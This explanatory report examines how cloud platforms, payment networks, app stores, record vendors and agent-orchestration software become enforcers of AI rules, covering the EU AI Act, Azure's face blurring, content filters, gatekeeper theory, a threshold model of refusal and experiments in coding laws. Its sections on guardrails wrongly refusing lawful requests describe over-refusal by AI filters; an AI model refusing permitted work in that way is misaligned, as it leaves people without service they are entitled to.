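# Cloud platforms, record systems and orchestration vendors as de facto enforcers of AI rules

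## How other companies' software comes to enforce AI rules

Legislatures, regulators and courts make rules about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do, and companies set others in contracts with one another. Other companies often apply these rules day to day. A cloud platform hosts the AI model, an app store distributes the product built on it, and a payment network processes the payments. Each runs software that checks what customers do and blocks some of it. These companies are intermediaries between the rule-maker and the party bound by the rule, and they can grant or cut off a service that party needs.

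Intermediaries usually set their conditions in an acceptable use policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with a service. They enforce it with two kinds of software. Abuse monitoring checks customers' activity for breaches, sometimes with help from human reviewers. Guardrails are filters outside the AI model that check its inputs, outputs or actions and can block them.

### One rule, from Brussels to a blurred face

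Emotion recognition, software that guesses what a person feels from their face or voice, shows how a rule spreads. The European Union's AI Act bans it in workplaces and education institutions, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as one of nine banned practices. Elsewhere the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Parliament and the Council, set these rules.

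Microsoft requires customers who rent AI models through its Azure cloud to follow a code of conduct, which it designed to "better align with emerging AI regulations" such as the AI Act. The code forbids customers to infer anyone's emotional state from facial expressions, movements or speech patterns in any setting. An advertising firm therefore can't use Azure's models to study volunteers' reactions to a film this way, even though the Act would allow it. Microsoft can change the code at any time and can cut off customers it thinks have broken it, at its "sole discretion".

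Platforms also enforce rules through configuration. By default, Microsoft turns on a filter meant to stop models that read images from identifying individuals or inferring sensitive attributes. Customers can adjust many of the filter settings, but according to an answer on Microsoft's support site, most need special approval to disable the default fully, and the defaults sometimes block legitimate inputs.

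In the last step, running code applies the rule. In *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, De Angeli (2025) described sending a picture to two OpenAI models on Azure and asking what expression the face was making. The models talked about posture instead, but the same two models described the expression when reached through OpenAI's own service. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure blurs every face before the image reaches the model, and that customers cannot turn this off. Nobody at Microsoft had considered De Angeli's request individually, because the engineers and managers who put the blur in place had already decided the outcome for every request about a face.

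The blur restricts more than the contractual rule it enforces. Microsoft's code of conduct expressly excludes the position of the mouth, "smile or frown", from its ban on inferring sensitive attributes, so the contract seems to let a customer ask whether someone in a photograph is smiling, but the blur prevents this.

The blur does not appear to be an attempt to apply the EU's ban. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 2023), by Be My Eyes, a company whose app describes pictures to blind people, reported before the AI Act became law that OpenAI's software might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions, which frustrated blind users. The Microsoft moderator also attributed the blur to privacy rules and the company's own principles, and did not mention emotion recognition. A private measure with other purposes therefore decides the same question as the law. This makes no difference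 to the person refused, but it matters to anyone who wants to close the gap, because amending the Act would not remove the blur.

### Declared rule, effective rule and drift

The declared rule is the rule as written by the body with authority to make it, in a statute, a regulation, a court order, or the contract that applies it. The effective rule is what the enforcing software and staff block, allow or punish in practice. Drift is the difference between the two, whether it was there from the start or grew over time. Over-enforcement means blocking or punishing what the declared rule allows, and under-enforcement means allowing what it forbids.

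To see how drift can be measured, suppose customers send 1,000 requests to an AI service, and the law forbids 40 of them. The service's filter blocks 90, including 30 of the forbidden ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law forbids | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Law allows | 60 | 900 | 960 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The filter blocks 60 of the 960 lawful requests, an over-enforcement rate of 6.25%, and misses 10 of the 40 unlawful ones, an under-enforcement rate of 25%. It handles 930 of the 1,000 requests correctly, but two-thirds of the requests it refuses are lawful. Comparing totals would also be misleading, because the filter blocks 50 more requests than the law forbids but makes 70 mistakes.

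The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how rare breaches are. If the law forbade only 4 requests in 1,000 and the filter's two error rates stayed the same, it would block 3 of those and about 62 lawful requests, so roughly 95% of its refusals would be wrong.

Cases of both errors are easy to find but harder to count. Another answer on Microsoft's support site concerns an organisation whose filter blocked phrases that doctors needed in clinical transcripts. It advised the organisation to open an urgent support ticket and apply for modified filters, submitting risk assessments, proof of compliance with health privacy law and examples of the blocked phrases. Errors may also be more common in some languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages and warns that quality might vary in others. The EU publishes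 its AI legislation in 24 languages, only six of which are among those eight.

The amount of drift depends on the standard used to measure it. Microsoft's general ban on emotion inference over-enforces the AI Act. If the standard is Microsoft's own contract, the ban is simply the declared rule, and only the blurring of smiles goes too far. Microsoft can reasonably answer that a company may sell a narrower service than the law permits, and that customers who dislike it can go elsewhere, as De Angeli could. That is a good answer while alternatives exist, but it gets weaker when rival services run similar filters, or when moving a whole business to another cloud would cost more than the lost feature is worth.

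### Three ways to become an enforcer

The law sometimes orders intermediaries to enforce rules, as when US law requires payment systems to block payments for unlawful online gambling. For AI, the EU came close to such an order with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It adds a ninth banned practice, which covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems intended for this, and to any system where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The preamble lists prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the measures that could count. Lawmakers prescribed none of them, so each company decides for itself what counts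 as adequate.

Liability and contracts can lead a company to enforce AI rules without any order to do so. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, responded to the new ban by advising providers of image, video and audio models to prioritise training-data filtering and input and output classifiers. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person who uses such a system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material, but a company that sells one is liable for missing safeguards whatever it intended. The preamble seeks to protect lawful uses, including medical simulations, clothes try-on apps and images whose subject has consented, but the ban sets no penalty for blocking them. A filter also cannot tell from a picture whether its subject consented. Microsoft's code of conduct avoids this difficulty by prohibiting all sexually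 explicit content. It also requires customers to put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" into their own applications, which makes them enforcers towards their own users.

A company may also choose to enforce rules on its own initiative. Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its facial recognition services and removed software that classified people by sensitive attributes, while saying it would continue to advocate laws on the subject. Its code of conduct now also forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States. Where no statute covers the same uses, the company's contract is the only declared rule, and the company writes it, judges violations and enforces it.

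### Five kinds of company

An intermediary's ability to enforce rules depends on what it can see and what it can cut off. Cloud platforms see account details and usage, and where they host the AI model they can also scan prompts and answers. They can refuse a single request or close the whole account. App stores see an app when its developer submits it and may later receive user reports, but they see very little of what happens on the phone. They can reject the app or remove it. Payment networks see the merchant, its line of business and the amount, but seldom what was sold. They can decline a payment or, through the merchant's bank, end the merchant's ability to take cards.

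Health record vendors make the software that hospitals and doctors use to keep patient files and handle doctors' orders. This software also influences which alerts and AI advice appear on screen and which outside programs can connect. Orchestration vendors make the software that runs AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. This software gives agents their tools, permissions and instructions and records what they do, so it can stop a single action before it takes effect.

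A single task can involve several of these companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the outside systems that a customer-service agent uses: a customer database, a ticketing tool, a payment gateway and an email or chat service. Each system's vendor can have its own terms and software to apply them.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate set of duties. Suppose a bank buys a recruiting agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. According to Nannini and colleagues, the model company is responsible for the model, the software firm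 is responsible for the agent as a system, and the bank has its own obligations as the deployer. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, the software firm and the bank both have heavy duties.

The cloud platform or orchestration vendor underneath may be none of these three, in which case the Act reaches it mainly through contract. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with models, tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The same article also gives suppliers a reason to write prohibitions into their terms. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can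 avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that nobody may change its system in that way. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model makers, system providers and deployers, which makes such agreements harder to write well.

Much of this is not yet in force because lawmakers moved the dates in July 2026. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated to October 2026, the original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the earlier ones also began. The ban on non-consensual intimate material followed on 2 December 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, and those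 for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The Act sets general requirements, such as human oversight and accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead, which carries no such presumption.

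Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how companies write their own account of what counts as an acceptable error rate or adequate human review. Courts and regulators, with nothing else to go by, may end up treating that account as the meaning of the law, though, as the article notes, a company's version may not survive review. The article is about providers of AI systems, but its argument plausibly extends to their suppliers. A firm that accepts its cloud platform's default filter has adopted the platform's reading of "adequate", as has every other customer that kept the default settings.

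### Why older industries matter as evidence

Intermediaries have no long record of enforcing the AI Act, because its high-risk rules are still a year or more away and its newest ban is only days old. Payment networks, app stores and health record vendors have worked under other people's rules for much longer, and their history includes lawsuits, audits and reversed decisions. That history helps show how companies behave when one kind of mistake is worse for them than the other, and whether anyone corrects them.

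Card networks and app stores are a weaker guide to error rates in enforcing AI rules. A card network mostly judges merchants, and an app store judges a product that stays the same until its next update. Software that enforces AI rules has to check behaviour one request at a time, often without knowing who is asking, for what purpose or with whose consent. The AI systems being checked also keep changing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which fits poorly with agents that adapt as they work. The filter is often a statistical model too, and its vendor can retrain it or change its threshold without any change to the law or the contract.

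## Theory: when outsourced enforcement should depart from the law

A vendor that sets a filter's threshold decides how much suspicion is enough to refuse a customer. A legislature that relies on companies to enforce its rules leaves that decision to them, usually without saying so. Lawyers and economists have studied such arrangements for decades, mostly those involving accountants, banks and employers. Their work helps explain why governments keep recruiting companies as enforcers, and why the rules companies enforce can drift from the law even when nobody intends it.

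### The case for private enforcers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. Kraakman used the term gatekeeper liability for cases where the third party can disrupt the misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts. Such liability works only if the wrongdoer needs that cooperation and cannot get it elsewhere, and if the gatekeeper can recognise misconduct at a tolerable cost.

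Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, described how US agencies require very large companies, which the paper calls enforcer-firms, to police other businesses. Facebook has to monitor the privacy practices of app developers, and American Express has to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres. Enforcer-firms write inspection rights into their contracts and can stop doing business with violators. This threat is serious because an app developer can't easily replace Facebook. Accountants, an older kind of gatekeeper, are in a weaker position because they work for the clients they are supposed to watch, and a client who dislikes the result can hire someone else.

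Enforcer-firms also have more staff and better information than most regulators. Goldman Sachs had about 950 people working on compliance in 2016, while the US consumer finance regulator had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Van Loo concludes that large firms should in theory be cheaper monitors than a public agency, but declines to endorse using them this way because the practice is too new and too little studied. Hickman also notes the lack of evidence in a review for Jotwell (2020).

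Cloud platforms fall between accountants and enforcer-firms. Their customers pay them, as clients pay accountants, but a start-up may be unable to run its product without its cloud account. A large AI developer that brings in much of a platform's revenue has far more power over it. The same platform could therefore enforce rules strictly against small customers and be reluctant to enforce them against its largest.

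Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the case for companies that rent out computing power, which they call compute providers. They propose four roles for them:

- Securers protect AI models and data from theft.
- Record keepers hold information about who used how much computing power.
- Verifiers check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they reported.
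- Enforcers restrict or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

The proposal covers only developers of the most advanced models, not services that sell access to ready-made models, so it would not apply to the Azure service that blurred De Angeli's photograph. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from data they already hold whether a customer is training a large model, and can count the computing operations involved. Without access to the customer's code or data, providers can't check what data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran, and they can't yet recognise and stop one particular model. They can easily close an account, so a penalty may affect more of the customer's business than the breach involved.

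Heim and colleagues built their proposal around Executive Order 14110, a US order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. They advise governments to write formal rules on who may use computing power at large scale and to add a process for appeals and corrective action, and this advice does not depend on the order.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in current AI rules. Governments struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements, and when they leave the job to industry, unelected people make choices about values. Hadfield and Clark propose a market of licensed private regulators. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and every car maker would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete on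 cost and efficiency. They would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets, so in principle they could not compete by being lenient. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a regulator might oversee.

Existing intermediaries lack most of what makes this proposal attractive. A cloud platform needs no licence to filter prompts, and usually no public body sets a target for its error rates or tests whether it meets one. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler advocated privatising law enforcement. *The Private Enforcement of Law* responded with a model of competing, profit-seeking enforcers, and explores the idea that private enforcement is clearly better in a narrower area than they believed.

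### Why the rule can change on the way

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates behaviour by making some actions possible and others impossible. A driver who breaks a legal speed limit can argue in court that an emergency excused it, but a driver whose car will not exceed the limit has no chance to make that argument. Software also applies whatever rule its makers wrote, including any mistakes they made in translating the law into code.

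Danielle Citron, another law professor, examined procedure in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which looked at US agencies that had automated decisions such as who qualifies for welfare. Programmers changed policies as they turned them into code, without the public notice and comment normally required before an agency changes a rule. People who lost benefits often could not find out which rule the computer had applied.

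Citron was writing about governments, which have legal duties of fair procedure. Customers of private enforcers have weaker protection. Van Loo points out that the US statutes on administrative procedure and freedom of information bind only government, and that courts have refused to treat private companies as arms of the state even when they run electric utilities or nursing homes. Consumers could in theory punish a bad enforcer by leaving, but they rarely switch banks or social networks, and they seldom see how a company enforces rules against others.

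The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower process, legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law regulates help to decide what it means. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges' deference to these measures grew over the period.

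European AI regulators differ greatly from American employment courts, but they seem to be starting from similar conditions, because the EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images leaves open which safeguards are adequate. If most providers buy similar filters, regulators may come to treat having a filter as adequate, no matter how often it fails.

### Who watches the gatekeeper

A government recruits gatekeepers because it can't watch everyone itself, so it also struggles to watch the gatekeepers. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* calls this the "monitoring paradox", because the skills that let gatekeepers detect wrongdoing also help them evade oversight. Its example is the US government's chronic failure to make employers check their workers' immigration status. It proposes giving other private parties, such as victims and informants, a reason to watch the gatekeepers.

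Liability can make the problem worse. Cunningham, in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that the threat of liability discourages gatekeepers from useful work such as detecting fraud. One plausible reason is that a company that finds a breach has to act on it, while one that never looked may be able to plead ignorance. Leniency towards companies that hire outside experts creates a similar difficulty. Eckstein and Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that public enforcers should credit companies for such advice only when the experts face a real threat of liability or at least some transparency.

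Some companies monitor others only for show. Van Loo cites a US lawsuit in which a health care company had sent written reprimands to a telemarketer. The health care company's representative then reassured the telemarketer by email that the aim was to "cover all bases so nobody can say that I never told them lol". When several companies deal with the same offender, each may also assume that another is checking.

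Financial ties weaken enforcement further. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company with a stake in an AI developer has unusually strong reasons to collude in false reporting, since both gain from the developer's progress. Hadfield and Clark name two earlier failures of private checking: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which the law shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded US oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX.

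### A simple model of when to block

These arguments identify reasons for drift without saying which way it will go. A small model of the company's choice helps. Suppose a company thinks that a customer is breaking a rule with probability p. If it serves a customer who is in breach, it loses L, which might include fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If it refuses a lawful customer, it loses V, mainly the profit from that customer. Serving the customer costs p × L on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × V, so a company that wants to keep its expected loss low refuses when

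p × L > (1 − p) × V

Adding p × V to both sides gives p × (V + L) > V, so the company refuses when

p > V / (V + L)

The threshold for refusing service depends only on the ratio of the two losses. With V = 1 and L = 99, the company refuses anyone it thinks more than 1% likely to be in breach. With V = 9 and L = 1, the threshold rises to 90%.

Suppose two companies with these thresholds use the same detector on the same 1,000 customers, 40 of whom are breaking the law. The detector sorts the customers into four groups by level of suspicion, and its estimates are accurate on average.

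| Suspicion | Customers | In breach | Lawful | Company A (V = 1, L = 99) | Company B (V = 9, L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 796 | serves | serves |
| 5% | 140 | 7 | 133 | refuses | serves |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | refuses | serves |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 1 | refuses | refuses |

Company A misses only 4 of the 40 breaches, but it over-enforces heavily. Of the 200 customers it refuses, 164 (82%) are lawful, and they make up 17% of all lawful customers. Company B refuses only one lawful customer but misses 21 breaches, more than half of the total. The results differ this much even though both companies face the same law, have the same information and are equally keen to avoid losses.

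A rule-maker that cared about everyone involved would choose a threshold in the same way, but would use the harm to society in place of the company's losses. If a missed breach did four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the best threshold would be 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At that threshold the company would serve the 5% group and refuse the 25% group, so A is too strict and B too lenient. Even the ideal threshold would produce 31 wrongful refusals and 11 missed breaches, so weak evidence alone causes some drift, and bad incentives add to it.

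Lawmakers can change a company's threshold without redefining what is forbidden. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images raises L and leaves V unchanged, so the model predicts more wrongful refusals, all else equal.

China has tried to limit both errors. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit gives companies a legal reason to care about wrongful refusals, which in effect raises V, but it is still loose where breaches are rare. If 40 of 1,000 real requests were forbidden, a service exactly at both limits would refuse 38 of them along with 48 lawful requests, so more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

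### What the model leaves out

The model lets the company only serve or refuse, although it could also pay someone to look more closely. A review that always found the truth would be worth most to a company at its threshold, where serving and refusing have the same expected cost, V × L / (V + L). That amount is always less than V (for Company A it is 0.99), so a company that follows only these incentives will never spend more on checking a case than the customer is worth to it, however much a refusal costs the customer. This may explain why small customers find it hard to get a human to look at their case.

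A company can also report a suspicion and leave the decision to someone else. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal to require this of gatekeepers, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, without also requiring them to stop the client. If reporting is easy and silence could have serious consequences for the company, it will report very weak suspicions, and the authorities may get more reports than they can read.

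Companies can also respond to liability by raising prices. When they can't tell honest customers from dishonest ones, the honest ones help pay for the risk. Those with thin margins may leave, in which case the rule has shut out lawful customers even though no company refused them.

Reputation and competition change the values in the formula. Public anger about a scandal raises L, and anger about censorship or arbitrary account closures raises V. V falls when customers have no alternative platform, because the platform loses almost nothing by wrongly refusing a customer who stays anyway. Competition can also weaken enforcement, since a customer acting unlawfully can move to a more lenient rival.

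The model can't represent a company that refuses a lawful customer because of political pressure. Officials may make serving that customer harmful to the company even when it believes that no breach has occurred, but the model ties the harm from serving someone to the chance that they are breaking a rule.

The model also has only one enforcer. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) criticised earlier theory for assuming a single gatekeeper when several interdependent ones usually work on a business transaction. An AI product often has several too. If three companies each wrongly refuse 5% of lawful requests, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of lawful requests fail. If all three use the same filter, the figure stays near 5%, but they all miss the same breaches.

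### Can governments order companies to look harder?

Better information would reduce both kinds of error, so governments may want companies to inspect more of what their customers do. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US Constitution limits such orders. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so it matters whether a cloud company that inspects a customer's data acts for itself or for the state.

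The closest precedents concern child sexual abuse material. US law requires online platforms to report any they find but does not require them to search for it. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court decided that Google had not become a government agent by scanning customers' files, partly because no statute compelled the scan. Lu concludes that a duty to report known misuse of computing power would probably survive a challenge. An order to search customers' data for dangerous AI models could make cloud companies government agents, because there is no public sign that they carry out such searches for their own purposes.

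Customers would also have to show that they reasonably expected privacy. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data meet this test, because encryption works like a lock on a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues instead that encryption resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not historically protect. Critics of Kerr answer that an outsider can learn a language but can't work out a well-made key. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since given more protection to mobile phones and location records because of how much they reveal.

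Information that customers hand to a company in the ordinary course of business has much less protection. Lu accepts that this information probably includes payment details and the amount of computing power used. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent to searches.

Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. An order to build a way around encryption would force a cloud company to write code that contradicts its public privacy promises. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016 when the FBI wanted software to unlock a shooter's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the court never settled the question. Other scholars reply that code written only to perform a function is not speech, which makes this the weaker of Lu's two arguments. The decisions that treat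 encryption code as speech, one of them later withdrawn, involved academics who wanted to share the code, not companies running a cloud service.

Lu disagrees with Heim and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Lu would allow governments to require reports of objective measurements, such as the computing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. Heim and colleagues rely mainly on similar information, and say their proposal covers a small number of large corporations, not private individuals. Both hope that new technical methods will let customers prove they comply without revealing their data. Lu concedes that the information easiest to collect may be a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

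The constitutional limits apply to companies that search on the government's orders, but largely not to those that search under their own terms of service. An American government that wants thorough inspection therefore has a reason to encourage it informally and let the companies set the rules, which makes the monitoring less subject to public procedure.

### What the theory predicts

The model and the arguments around it lead to predictions that records from older industries and from AI platforms can test:

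- Companies over-enforce where the law or their business partners punish them for letting a breach through and nobody punishes them for a wrongful refusal.
- They under-enforce where a breach earns them money and is hard to detect, especially if they own part of the business they are checking.
- Small customers lose access on weaker evidence than large ones, and fewer of them get a human review.
- Blocking increases after a scandal or a new penalty, even if the definition of the forbidden conduct stays the same.
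- Where the authorities also penalise wrongful refusals, companies make fewer of them.
- When a neutral reviewer looks at a sample of refusals, companies with the most to fear from a missed breach have the largest share overturned.

Testing the last prediction requires a random sample of refusals, because customers who appeal may have better cases than those who give up. It would count against the model if companies with very different risks had similar shares of wrongful refusals, or if large and small customers received the same treatment.

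None of this shows how large the drift is. Companies do not publish their estimates of L and V and may never have worked them out, and the error rates depend just as much on the quality of the detector. The 1% threshold shuts out one lawful customer in six with the detector in the table, but it would do little harm if Company A's detector could separate lawful from unlawful customers almost perfectly.

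## Experiments: what happens when people turn a law into code

Company A and Company B in the model both knew exactly what the law forbade and differed only in how much suspicion they needed before refusing a customer. A real company first has to turn the rule into a program, which researchers have watched people do in experiments. The participants didn't risk fines or lost customers, so commercial motives can't explain the drift that followed.

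### One speed limit, 52 programs

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, even though the programmers all used the same data and a speed limit seems to need no interpretation.

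The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and they had two weeks. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Other students worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and one group also received a spoken briefing. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more speeding tickets than a police officer would, since most officers overlook the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit.

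Much of the spread came from how the programs counted offences. An officer with a speed gun can't follow a car continuously, so police rarely have to decide how many offences a driver commits in three minutes of speeding. A sensor keeps taking readings, so the programmer has to choose. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second, and a driver stays 2 miles per hour over the limit for three minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets, one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one ticket, and one that tolerates 5 miles per hour over the limit issues none. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer stretch of speeding was a worse offence. Hills were a further complication, because they pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it.

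Strictly speaking, the tolerant program under-enforces the law, and 180 tickets for one stretch of road is hard to defend as what any legislature meant. The single ticket fits the stated rule best, but it would still be harsher than drivers are used to, because police have long enforced the rule with some tolerance.

The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all the programmers said no except one, who would accept if she could secretly exempt herself. The researchers also warned against outsourcing the coding of laws to third parties, because seemingly minor details change the results so much that someone with real rule-making authority should settle them.

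Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) took the argument further in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. A program's designers have to settle every question of context in advance, whereas an officer or judge can respond to the case at hand. They therefore want to keep human judgement somewhere in the process whenever another part of it is automated. They accept that human discretion can be biased, while a program treats the same input the same way every time. But that consistency holds only within one program, and across the 52 programs a driver's punishment depended on who had written the code.

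Even precisely drafted laws can produce bad results when turned into code. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects numerical rules from European traffic law that have strange or unwanted consequences when taken literally, and notes that lawmakers could have missed some of these consequences even if they had written the rules as code. Software that implemented such a rule exactly would enforce the lawmakers' mistake.

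### Fifteen tools from one bankruptcy statute

None of the 52 programmers had legal training. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested the common recommendation to put a lawyer on the team in *Code-ifying the Law*, a study of 25 people in 15 teams. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. Each team had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that asks people about their situation and predicts how the law applies to them.

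The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from certain kinds of fraud and theft, child support, alimony, and student debt unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so someone who owes child support can still get relief from other debts. They disagree about what undue hardship means. Most apply a strict three-part test, but some weigh all the circumstances.

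Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice on the three kinds of debt. The other 13 made mistakes on the part of the law that courts agree on. Some teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Others built tools that let a person escape debts from fraud by enrolling as a student. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but concluded that the text required it.

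| | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **The three kinds of debt** | | |
| Correct and complete advice | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Left the exception out | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter and more precise | 0 | 5 |
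| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Only the teams with law students recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, and five of those six teams then resolved the ambiguity against the debtor. Many law students replaced the courts' phrase "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number. Courts have cancelled the student loans of people with incomes well above that line. The teams gained nothing from refusing relief but over-enforced because the strict version was easier to code.

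The mixed teams also lost information between the law student and the programmer. Most law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and these often left out what should happen to someone with several kinds of debt. Programmers treated the outline or flowchart as final even when their partner corrected it aloud. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The one mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the statute together. Its law student learned how the program worked and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code.

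These samples are too small to show that lawyers don't help. One success in six teams is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, and one in nine with anything up to about 48%. The results do show that adding a lawyer is not enough by itself.

The participants did not recognise their tools' errors. Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks without legal training could use the tool to decide real cases and record its output as the official outcome. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the six law students did. Four of the law students would, however, have put their tool on a public website to give advice.

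Another common proposal is to automate only precise rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules, which spell out exactly what to do, are easy to code, and that a person should decide wherever the law calls for judgement. The bankruptcy tools support leaving judgement to a person, since teams that tried to code "undue hardship" changed its meaning. But 13 teams also got the prescriptive part wrong, which is a reason not to rely on prescriptive rules being easy to code.

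### Experienced coders disagree too

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal language for duties, permissions and exceptions. In the first round, none of their rules matched exactly and about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a shared vocabulary and tried again, 10% to 30% of the rules matched exactly and 26% to 53% matched in meaning.

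Two differently built rules can still give the same answer in most cases, so these percentages overstate how often people would face different decisions. The differences still make it harder to judge a translation's accuracy. The same paper points out that every encoding is an interpretation, and that some jurisdictions have no authoritative version to check it against. A score for a language model's translation may therefore measure agreement with whichever expert wrote the reference version. If two experts agree on only half their rules, a model that matches one of them on half the rules may be doing as well as the other expert.

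### Coverage and faithfulness

Language models can now translate a written policy into formal rules that software can apply to an AI agent's actions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, do this with Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. Their software checks each action against these rules before it takes effect. It can guarantee that no forbidden action gets through, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and has accurate information. The guarantee covers the formal rules but not the written policy. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the language model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition when translating the policy.

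They therefore require two checks before anyone enforces a translated policy:

- **Coverage** means that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the written policy.
- **Faithfulness** means that the requirements a formal rule claims to encode actually justify it.

The bankruptcy tool that left out undue hardship fails on coverage, and the tools that added the poverty line fail on faithfulness. Escher and colleagues recall another failure of faithfulness, a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no legal text on the subject. Either failure can cause either kind of drift. Software under-enforces a policy when its translator omits a prohibition or invents an exception, and over-enforces it when the translator omits an exception or invents a prohibition.

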